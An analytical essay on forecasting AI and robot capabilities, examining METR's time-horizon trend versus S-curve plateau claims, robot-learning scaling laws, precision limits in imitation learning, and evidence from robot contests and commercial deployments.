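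METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures AI systems by their time horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds on 50% of attempts. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it. To estimate the horizon, METR times people on each task, has the AI attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve to the AI's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

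In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which amounts to fitting an exponential to the horizon itself.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially* (9 February 2026) that a plateau was about as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to METR's raw time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, where growth stops accelerating, fell on 6 June 2025, about eight months before the paper. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its midpoint was far in the future.

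The difference comes largely from how each method counts errors. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% error counts the same for every model. On the raw scale, errors are measured in minutes and squared. METR's horizon estimates were then 5.4 minutes for the original GPT-4 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a 10% error on the newer model counts about 1,000 times as much. The raw fit therefore depends almost entirely on a handful of models from 2025, while the logarithmic fit gives equal weight to the years when horizons were seconds or minutes long. Neither method is wrong in itself, but a few recent readings, each with a wide margin of error, are a weak basis for finding a bend in the trend.

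On the raw scale, the S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison isn't fair, because METR had not chosen its curve to minimise errors on that scale. Ge and colleagues also measured the fit on the same data they had used to draw the curve. Nordhaus's combined formula had fitted its own data well too, but it later failed at forecasting.

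They also offered a second model, which multiplies the ability of a basic language model by the gain from training it to reason step by step. Each factor follows its own S-curve, with a midpoint of 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's path was similar to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattened unless there was a new breakthrough. The overall trend is an envelope of successive S-curves, as in electronics.

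Ge and colleagues also proved that if several technologies multiply each other's effect and their midpoints are evenly spaced, the total keeps growing until the last midpoint and then levels off. In their formula, the growth rate falls along the way. With four technologies, all four are growing at first, then three, then two, then one, so progress keeps its pace only if new technologies keep arriving.

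### How the S-curve fared

We can estimate the ceiling of Ge and colleagues' simple S-curve, which they didn't print, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. METR had measured 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve's value at its midpoint, 6 June, was therefore around 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of around 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

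In December 2025 METR had already published a higher horizon, 289 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Ge and colleagues didn't include. Its margin of error ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so it did not refute the ceiling. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date of their paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its horizon as 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. Even 5 hours is well above 200 minutes.

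In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The table compares the 27-hour horizon with forecasts for November 2026. The exponential forecasts start from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes a year earlier and use growth rates that METR calculated from its original task set.

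| Curve | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025 | at most about 3 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days (trend since 2019) | 10 hours |
| Doubling every 165 days (trend since 2023) | 13 hours |
| Doubling every 109 days (trend since 2024) | 30 hours |
| Best public model, as measured | up to 27 hours |

The simple S-curve gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of about eight, and the original seven-month doubling gave one that was too low by a factor of two to three. Only the trend since 2024 came close, and in late 2025 it wasn't obvious that a forecaster should prefer two years of data to seven. Farmer and Lafond had found that longer records give better forecasts of cost, which would have favoured the slower trend.

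METR changed its tasks in January 2026, which makes the comparison less exact. It expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. This raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered the figures for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the AI models had not changed. But raising the S-curve's ceiling by the same 55% only brings it to about five hours, so the new tasks can't explain why the forecast failed.

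Ge and colleagues said that they were not making a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they were right that the data to 2025 couldn't rule out a plateau. Their second model is harder to judge because it predicts a plateau only if there are no further breakthroughs. Growth continued after July 2026, which counts against the model unless a breakthrough came in time. Supporters of such a claim would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough to make it testable.

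The outcome rules out a ceiling at about three hours on tasks like these, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. By the rule above, the new readings give little evidence about a ceiling ten times higher than the latest one.

### What the time horizon measures

METR's figures are least certain for the most capable models. The method requires tasks that a model can do and harder ones that it can't, and by early 2026 METR was running out of the harder ones. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might change the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14 hours to 8 or 20. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task set. Longer tasks are expensive to add. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000. For 26 of the 31 longest tasks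 in that set, METR used estimates of human time instead of timing anyone.

These uncertainties make it hard to say how fast the horizon is growing, but they give little reason to doubt that it has passed three hours.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. They found that a task's estimated difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains.

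Part of the rapid growth up to 2024 may therefore reflect this easy stretch, since GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, at the start of the stretch, and that of OpenAI's o1 was about 40 minutes, at the end. The stretch can't explain the growth since then, because beyond it longer tasks do seem to be harder. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

The shape of such a curve, and so whether AI appears to be "accelerating", depends partly on the choice of scale. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores may show which of two models is better but not how much better. For example, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests of 179 models into a single index, on which the best models improved by a constant 0.55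 points a year. The same progress is exponential when measured in time horizons. A ceiling doesn't depend on the scale in this way, because a machine that never manages a certain task fails at it on every scale.

Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks are contrived. A computer can score them, they involve no other people or agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. METR acknowledges much of this, and found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

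The best evidence on how much this matters comes from inside AI companies. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark forecasts with the success of AI agents on actual research work at OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. At Google, they did so on tasks of about 9 minutes. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

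Some of the gap comes from how people measure time. METR's testers start a task without any background, like new employees, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. That leaves a three- to fourfold gap.

By a rough calculation, the gap is also smaller at a success rate of 50%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve of METR's type drawn through these figures puts the 50% horizon at roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is about a twelfth of the 27 hours on METR's tests, and the difference between experts and newcomers could explain nearly all of that gap. On these estimates, the horizon on real work doubled about every five months. Researchers may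 have handed over harder work as the agents improved, in which case the true growth was faster.

So Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to treat benchmark horizons as the length of job a company can safely hand over to an agent. Agents were also improving quickly at real work, so the comparison isn't evidence of a plateau. Their reliability was improving more slowly, and for many jobs reliability matters more. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

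Much of the evidence that could settle how fast AI is improving at real work is private. According to Naam, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

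### From software to robots

One of the hardest tasks in METR's 228-task set is to repair the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that the robot follows a curved path quickly even when its wheels slip. Lee reports that this takes a person about 30 hours. An AI that succeeds has shown that it can do useful robot programming, but not that it can grip or balance anything.

Human time is also a doubtful measure of physical difficulty. A person can pick up a full glass in two seconds but may need several minutes to multiply two long numbers on paper. Picking up the glass is far harder for a machine. METR's scale would still rank it among the easiest tasks, since two seconds was roughly GPT-2's time horizon in 2019. Before anyone draws a trend in robots' time horizons, they need to check that tasks that take people longer are also harder for robots, as Nguyen and Fithian did for software.

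It also isn't safe to assume that robots follow the software trend a few years behind. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The lag may stay constant for one kind of work and grow for another.

A success rate of 50% is also far too low for most robots. METR doesn't report horizons at 99%, because measuring them would take many more tasks. To be 95% sure that a robot spills a glass on fewer than one trip in a hundred, an engineer has to see about 300 trips without a spill. This is harder than testing software, because copies of a software agent can make 300 attempts at once, while one robot has to climb the stairs 300 times, and the engineer may have to start again after changing its software.

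Progress in software can still help robots, since better AI can write better control programs and software has sometimes been the bottleneck. Forecasting how much it will help would require a record of robots attempting the same task to the same standard over many years. If the forecast errors behave as they do for costs, basing a ten-year forecast on ten yearly changes instead of five would cut its variance by about a third.

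## Scaling experiments with robot-learning models

Nobody has a long record of robots attempting the same task year after year, but scaling experiments can provide a different kind of trend. Researchers train many versions of one kind of model, from small to large, and measure how performance changes with model size, data or computation rather than over time. They can then train a still larger model and check whether the curve predicted its performance.

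### How a scaling experiment works

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers fix the kind of model, the training data and a measure of error.
2. They train models with different numbers of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and count the arithmetic operations in each training run.
3. They measure each model's error on data that it did not see in training, and keep the lowest error for each amount of computation.
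4. They fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results of the smaller models.
5. They use the formula to predict the errors of the larger models, and compare.

The standard formula is

L(C) = E + A·C^α.

L is the error and C is the training computation. A and α are fitted numbers, and α is negative, so the second term shrinks as C grows. In one of the robot fits below, α is −0.151, so ten times as much computation cuts the second term by 29%, and halving that term takes about 100 times as much. E is the irreducible error, which remains however large C becomes.

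E is specific to one dataset, one kind of model and one measure, so it isn't a general ceiling on capability. If a video doesn't show how heavy a closed box is, no model can predict from the video exactly how far the box will slide when pushed. A force sensor might supply the missing information and lower E. E also limits how well a model predicts rather than how often a robot succeeds. A robot may wrongly predict the folds in a tablecloth and still pick up the cup.

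*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces these laws to language models, where some trends held while model size, data or computation grew more than ten-million-fold. It also cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers in which robot performance generally improved according to a power law, the kind of formula shown above. But that analysis averages over very different tasks and measures, so experiments that vary one thing at a time are more informative.

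### RoboJEPA and its two floors

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) ran a scaling experiment on world models, which predict what a robot's cameras will show after a given movement. To act, the robot tries out thousands of possible movements in the model and chooses the ones whose predicted result looks most like a photograph of the goal. The researchers trained models of eight sizes, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, on data that included 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot. They measured error as the average gap between predicted and actual image features (numerical summaries of an image) over nine steps in unfamiliar scenes.

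They compared the standard law with a "second-order" one,

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C),

in which the exponent itself changes with computation. They fitted both to models of up to 2 billion parameters and predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion ones. On recordings from a real robot arm, the standard law missed by 0.0020 on average and the second-order law by 0.0006. In simulated kitchens the misses were 0.0037 and 0.0014.

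The next table uses their fitted values for the real arm.

| Training operations | Standard law | Second-order law |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.286 | 0.288 |
| 10²¹ | 0.255 | 0.256 |
| 10²² | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| 10²³ | 0.219 | 0.223 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.200 | 0.218 |
| Unlimited (E) | 0.182 | 0.218 |

The curves are almost identical up to 10²² operations, but they differ on how much the largest model, trained with 9.5 × 10²² operations, could still gain from more computation. The gain is almost nothing under the second-order law and substantial under the standard law. For the simulated kitchens, the two estimates of E are 0.171 and 0.075, and a third formula gives 0.046. The same difficulty arises in estimating the ceiling of an S-curve from early data.

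The second-order law predicted the held-out models best, and Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to saturation on the data they have. However, they chose the law because of those predictions, so the held-out models were not an independent test of it. The 8-billion model also needs only 3.8 times as much computation per training step as the 2-billion one, so if both trained for the same number of steps, the test extrapolated less than fourfold. Below about 10¹⁸ operations, the fitted formula gives lower errors for less training, which is absurd. The formula describes the measured range well, but that doesn't justify trusting it a thousandfold beyond that range.

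E was not a fixed limit even for this family of models. The fitted E fell, with no new recordings, when Zholus and colleagues added sharper images in the last phase of training and trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. In earlier experiments with an older image encoder, the network that turns pictures into features, their models often collapsed beyond a certain size. Someone who had stopped there could easily have mistaken a fault in the encoder for a limit on world models.

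### From prediction error to success

Better world models made simple planning more successful in the simulated kitchens. Robots could reach a given position once their models had been trained with about 10²⁰ operations, and could do so while holding an object at about 3 × 10²⁰. But when an appliance blocked the direct path, model quality was only weakly linked to success, and the 300-million-parameter model did better than the 1-billion-parameter one. Training the models to predict ten steps ahead made the link clear again. Even then, robots got around the obstacle only from about 10²¹ operations, and none could push an object towards a target until about 10²². Prediction error can therefore fall smoothly through a long period of total failure at a task before robots succeed.

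On a real arm, the results depended on the task. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Task | 22M | 50M | 100M | 300M | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 30 | 30 | 27 | 37 | 50 | 43 | 60 | 67 |
| Lift and hold | 2 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 24 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Pick and place | 17 | 13 | 10 | 17 | 10 | 31 | 21 | 27 |

Grasping and lifting clearly improved with size. Pick-and-place may have improved too, but with 30 trials, an observed rate of 27% is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 44%. (Zholus and colleagues report 30 trials for every entry, but a rate of 2% is impossible with 30 trials.) This type of arm can also do better than 27% on pick-and-place. π0.5, a model that follows written instructions and had extra training on data from this type of robot, reached 53%, although it scored 0% on lifting. The differences in training and instructions make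 this a loose comparison, but they also show that one model's plateau is weak evidence about another's.

Prediction error is an imperfect guide partly because mistakes accumulate. A robot that copies demonstrations may make a small error that puts it in a situation no demonstration covered, where its next action is worse. *Physical AI* shows that if such a robot errs with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, its extra error over T steps can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to T²ε. A task with ten times as many steps can then produce a hundred times as much extra error. An expert who corrects the robot in the situations it actually reaches can reduce the growth to roughly T.

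The monograph also cites the robomimic experiment, in which the version of a model with the lowest prediction error performed significantly worse than the version that succeeded most often. But in a scaling study of self-driving cars based on 500,000 hours of driving, both prediction and driving performance improved with more computation. The relation between prediction error and performance therefore has to be checked for each kind of task before a forecast of lower error can be used to predict a more capable robot.

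### More data, larger models and more variety

Zholus and colleagues worked with public recordings, but the company Generalist AI has far more data of its own. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation in homes, warehouses and workplaces. On a task missing from the training data, models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving during training, while those with 7 billion kept improving. A company that had trained no models larger than 1 billion parameters might have concluded that more data was useless.

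For the larger models, Generalist fitted the error on a task after some practice with

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α,

where D is the amount of earlier training data, D_c is a fitted constant and α is here positive. This formula has no E, so the predicted error falls to zero with unlimited data. The company's fit therefore can't count as evidence that there is no floor, because the formula assumed as much from the start. Its tests on real robots do show that more of this earlier training raised success rates.

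Five months later, the company's next model, GEN-1, had over half a million hours of data. Generalist compared average success on three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. The rate was 19% without the earlier training, 64% with GEN-0 and 99% with GEN-1, so 64% was not a ceiling. But the result is a poor test of the scaling law, because the company also changed its training methods, added learning by trial and error, and changed how the model runs. Failures fell from 36% to 1% while the data only about doubled, so most of the gain probably came from something other than the amount of data. Generalist also acknowledges that some of the tasks it tried don't reach 99%.

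Almost all of this experience came from devices worn by people, and each task needed only about an hour of robot data. This bears on the argument that robots lack data. *Physical AI* summarises a Toyota Research Institute study which also found that models given broad training first needed only a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new task.

The variety of training data can matter more than the amount. The monograph describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues on robots that learn one task by imitation. Success in new places with new objects rose roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. Extra demonstrations in the same places stopped helping beyond a certain number. Using this finding, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90% of the time on two tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. If the researchers had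 plotted success only against the number of demonstrations from one kitchen, they would have found a plateau and missed that they could easily raise success further by collecting data in more places with more objects.

Training on a wider variety of robot bodies also helps. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single controller on about 1,000 computer-generated robots with two, four or six legs. Adding new bodies improved its performance on unfamiliar ones substantially more than adding data for the same bodies did, and the best controller worked on two real robots without further training. However, these experiments tested walking, and handling objects may not follow the same pattern.

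Performance can still plateau when training data are varied. In a study of pushing objects across a table, adding simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the real data grew too. *Physical AI* concludes that researchers have not yet established universal scaling exponents for robots, or a dependable link between prediction error and success.

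A scaling law also doesn't cover robots that learn in some other way. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) connected the language model GPT-6 Astra to a robot's tools and let it build a library of skills from a few demonstrations, without changing any model's parameters. The system averaged 99.9% success on LIBERO, a standard set of manipulation tests, and 92.4% on a version with altered conditions. Nie and colleagues also hypothesize a scaling law for such a system, in which errors on future tasks fall towards a floor as useful experience accumulates.

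### The Curse of Precision

The most explicit claim of a limit in this field concerns fine tolerances. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked how many demonstrations a robot needs as a task requires more precision. They used a standard imitation-learning method and a simulated arm with one fixed camera and one on its wrist. In the main task, the arm inserts a square peg into a square hole, with a clearance that ranged from 10 millimetres down to 4. They also had robots stack thin blocks and roll a ball to a target. They did more than 100 training runs, and the numbers of demonstrations they mention range from 200 to 2,000. They measured success directly because they had found that the error in the robot's predicted movements didn't reliably track it.

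At any one clearance, failures fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. Doubling the demonstrations cut failures by about 39% at a clearance of 10 millimetres but only 12% at 4 millimetres. The ball task first needed a larger network. With the smaller one, success stayed low and didn't improve predictably as data increased, much as with Generalist's 1-billion-parameter models.

From these curves, Xu and colleagues estimated the N needed for a given success rate at each clearance, and fitted

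log N = m/(P − c) + n.

As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit, and so does N. For the peg, c is 2.35 millimetres. For 90% success, m is 28.62 and n is 7.42. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its two sets of fitted values agree only if it is 2. At a clearance of 5 millimetres, the calculation is as follows:

- P − c is 2.65, and 28.62/2.65 is 10.80.
- Adding 7.42 gives 18.22.
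- N is 2 to the power 18.22, or about 305,000 demonstrations.

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | For 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 305,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 28.5 million |
| 3 mm | 1.9 million | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2.35 mm | no finite number | no finite number |

One study that *Physical AI* cites collected 135 demonstrations an hour by remote control. At that rate, collecting the 28.5 million demonstrations needed to teach one robot to put one kind of peg in a hole would take about 211,000 hours, not far short of the length of the whole GEN-0 dataset. Collecting the number needed for 3 millimetres would take 2.6 billion years.

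To find out what sets the limit, Xu and colleagues changed one part of the setup at a time:

| Setup | Limit c |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.35 mm |
| No wrist camera | 3.85 mm |
| More direct demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| Less varied scenes | 1.00 mm |

The demonstrations came from a script that was given the exact position of every object. The original script was cautious and realigned the peg twice at the mouth of the hole. It succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 millimetres, but its corrections made the next action hard for the robot to infer from the images. A more direct script succeeded about half the time. Xu and colleagues kept only its successful attempts, and the robot learned better from them.

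The motors don't set the limit. The simulated arm was the same throughout, and at 5 millimetres the learner would need hundreds of thousands of demonstrations to match what the script could do with it. The value of c changed with what the robot could see, how the script taught it and how much the scenes varied. The learning method may matter as much, but Xu and colleagues used only one for each task, so they can't tell. They also haven't measured c on a physical robot, where loose joints might raise it and a sense of touch might lower it. As they point out, engineers have long achieved high precision without demonstrations by programming the robot with an explicit model of itself and its surroundings. The limit is specific to the technology, and it is useful because it indicates when a better camera would help more than another thousand demonstrations.

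The limit c may not exist. Most of the large values of N are themselves extrapolations. The one for 90% success at 4 millimetres is about 14,000 times the largest number of demonstrations the paper reports using, and nobody tested the peg at 3 millimetres. The formula log₂ N = 248/P² + 8.5 fits the 90% estimates nearly as well, and formulas of the same shape do about as well for the lower success rates. None of these formulas has a limit above zero. At 3 millimetres, this alternative gives about 70 billion demonstrations instead of 3 × 10¹⁵. Collecting that many demonstrations of the same kind is infeasible in either case, but only the original formula implies that no number would be enough at 2.35 millimetres.

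## What robots do in trials and at work

Robot makers often choose their own tests, as Generalist did when it tested GEN-1 on tasks with boxes, phones and vacuum cleaners. Public contests and workplaces are tougher tests because someone else sets the task and outsiders see the failures.

A single success, even one seen only in a genuine video, refutes the claim that no robot can do a task, while any number of failures shows only that the robots tested couldn't do it yet. But a video is poor evidence of reliability if the maker chose which attempt to show. Suppose a robot folds a shirt correctly on 5% of attempts. If its makers film 50 attempts, they have a 92% chance of getting at least one good video.

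Measuring progress requires repeating a similar trial. In June 2015 the US military research agency DARPA held the finals of its Robotics Challenge. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks of the kind needed at a disaster site, such as driving a vehicle, turning a valve and climbing stairs. People directed the robots remotely. Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, and many robots fell over. The challenge ended with these finals, so they provide a starting point for comparison, but there are no later results from the same course.

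### Faster than the human record

Beijing has held a half marathon for humanoid robots two years in a row. In April 2025, 21 robots started and six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). Operators had to guide the robots throughout, and every finisher took more than two and a half hours (China Today, 2026, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*). A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record.

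Robots improved similarly at the World Humanoid Robot Games, a separate contest. The table combines the half-marathon times with sprint results from *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half marathon | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |
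| 400 metres | 88.03 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |

By 2026, humanoid robots could outrun people. A forecaster extrapolating from the decade before 2025, when such robots stumbled, would probably not have predicted this.

Only about 40% of the robots in the 2026 half marathon navigated by themselves, while operators steered the rest, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The half-marathon time in the table belongs to a robot that navigated by itself. A remotely controlled robot finished sooner, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but the organisers multiplied remotely controlled robots' times by 1.2 (Globeistan, *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*, 2026), which raised its time to just under 58 minutes.

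Teams could also pick up robots that fell. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) reports that the winner needed help to get up after a collision near the finish. Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) reports that the robots in the 100-metre final at the Games collapsed one after another after crossing the line, and that people carried some of them away on stretchers. So robots can cover 100 metres in under nine seconds, but they had not shown that they could reliably stay on their feet afterwards.

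### Housework in simulation

The BEHAVIOR Challenge tests robots on whole household tasks, though only in simulation. Its robot has wheels, two arms with simple grippers, and cameras on its head and wrists. A trial counts as a full success if the robot meets every goal condition. Otherwise it earns partial credit, called a Q-score, for the fraction of conditions met. In 2025 the winning entry fully completed 12.4% of its trials on the held-out test and had an average Q-score of 0.26, according to the challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

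The 2026 contest was harder in some ways. It kept the 50 tasks from 2025, added 50 new ones, and cut the time limit from twice the length of the average human demonstration to one and a half times (*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, 2026). Entrants could train on 1,950 hours of demonstrations in which people operated the simulated robot, according to the organisers' page, BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026).

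Performance rose anyway. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives one entry's results on the public test set, with ten trials of each task. The entry's Q-score was 0.65 or higher on half of the 100 tasks, so its average must have been at least 0.325. The 2025 winner scored 0.26 on that year's public set. The 2026 figures come from the team's own tests, and the tasks are not identical to those used in 2025, but a plateau at the 2025 level looks unlikely.

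Partial credit can be misleading. That entry averaged 0.70 both at cooking a frozen pie and at tidying a bathroom, but it fully completed the pie in seven of ten trials and the bathroom in only two. Partial completion may still be useful when tidying a bathroom, but not when cooking a pie.

The entry that came second in 2026 shows how much success depends on the task. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) lists the percentage of full successes in three rounds of validation, including these:

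| Task | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store honey | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Make microwave popcorn | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Dispose of glass | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| Cook cabbage | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Vacuum floors | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Make pizza | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests ten trials per round. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 17% to 69%, so the swings for cabbage may be chance. But chance can't explain the difference between honey and pizza, so an average "housework score" would be a poor guide to whether a robot could do any particular chore.

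Some of the 2025 failures also depended on the method. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) tested AI agents, which write and revise robot programs, on six tasks where the 2025 entries had struggled. The agents averaged a Q-score of 46.5%, ranging from 9% on one task to 100% on another. They had advantages, including 128 practice episodes per task, pictures of a successful attempt and feedback from a second AI model. The comparison therefore shows that the earlier results were not a ceiling, but not that the agents' method is better under equal conditions.

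Real robots have begun to attempt chores of similar length. At the 2026 Robot Games, application events included continuous work lasting 20 to 30 minutes. Robots from Galbot won the home, restaurant and retail contests without remote control. Galbot's founder, Wang He, told Global Times that robots can handle clothes after training on suitable data but may succeed less often with unfamiliar objects or surroundings.

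### How small errors add up

Long tasks are hard partly because every step is another chance to fail. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
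| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |

A robot that gets nine steps in ten right almost never finishes a 100-step task. Cutting its error rate tenfold raises its completion rate to 37%, and another tenfold cut raises it to 90%. Someone who counted only completed tasks could see no progress for years and then a sudden jump, even though errors per step had fallen steadily. A row of zeros, like the one for pizza, is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling.

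The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about short demonstrations. A robot that completes a ten-step task nine times in ten has a success rate of about 99% per step, which is still far too low for a long chore without help.

The formula underestimates success when a robot can notice a mistake and try again. If the robot corrects nine in ten of its failures, a 99% success rate per step effectively becomes 99.9%. A person who picks up a fallen robot also raises its success rate, so the rate means little without a record of human help.

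Failures may also cluster in a few difficult trials rather than occur at random. In Robot Learning Collective's *Winning BEHAVIOR 1K Challenge*, the 2025 winners report that some tasks were almost solved except from particularly tricky starting conditions. When failures cluster this way, a robot finishes more tasks than the formula predicts from its average success per step.

### Robots with jobs

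Businesses can keep errors from compounding by giving robots work in which one mistake doesn't spoil the next step, such as sorting packages. The roboticist Ken Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes sorting machines for postal and warehouse facilities. Goldberg writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that the machines work autonomously but drop a package a few times an hour, and that people help when this happens.

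Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of robot data. If those 22 years are running time, the machines handled about 520 packages an hour, and three drops an hour would be a failure rate of roughly one package in 170. In a sorting centre, someone picks up the dropped parcel and the machine carries on. But if any error ended the task, a robot with that error rate per step would finish a 100-step task only 55% of the time.

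Robotaxis need human help too. Goldberg notes that the company Waymo operates them in several American cities, with staff who log in remotely to guide a car in unfamiliar circumstances. Running a car without a driver in it is an achievement, but for forecasting jobs, the important number is how many cars one remote helper can look after.

Sales figures for humanoid robots are easier to find than records of their working hours. The Chinese companies AGIBOT and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 robots in 2025, according to a count by the research firm Omdia reported by Associated Press. These figures don't show how long the robots work or how often people have to intervene. Scientific American reports that most humanoids are still learning, either in simulators or with people operating them. The company 1X has offered a $20,000 home robot with limited autonomy, so employees will sometimes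 control it remotely and teach it new tasks, according to Deccan Herald.

The human shape may make a robot less reliable. Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* argues that a humanoid with about 200 independent movements can't match the uptime of an industrial arm with six, however good each part is. Suppose each movement needs one joint, each joint has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any day, and one failure stops the machine. The arm would then stop about once every four and a half years, and the humanoid about once every 50 days.

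However, the robot in the BEHAVIOR Challenge has only 18 joints in its torso and arms, so 200 is a pessimistic assumption for current machines. Better joints, or a body that can keep working with one joint broken, would also change the result. The argument supports using a simple arm where one is enough, but it doesn't set a limit on what humanoids can learn to do.

### Stiff bodies

In August 2025 Hamed Rajabi, who directs a research group at London South Bank University, argued that humanoid robots have a design flaw. They rely on a central "brain" to control a stiff body, because their makers are mostly software companies. Rajabi wants materials and structures that adapt by themselves ("mechanical intelligence") to do more of the work. For example, a running hare's tendons absorb the shock of each landing and return the energy, and the soft flesh of a hand moulds itself to whatever it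 holds.

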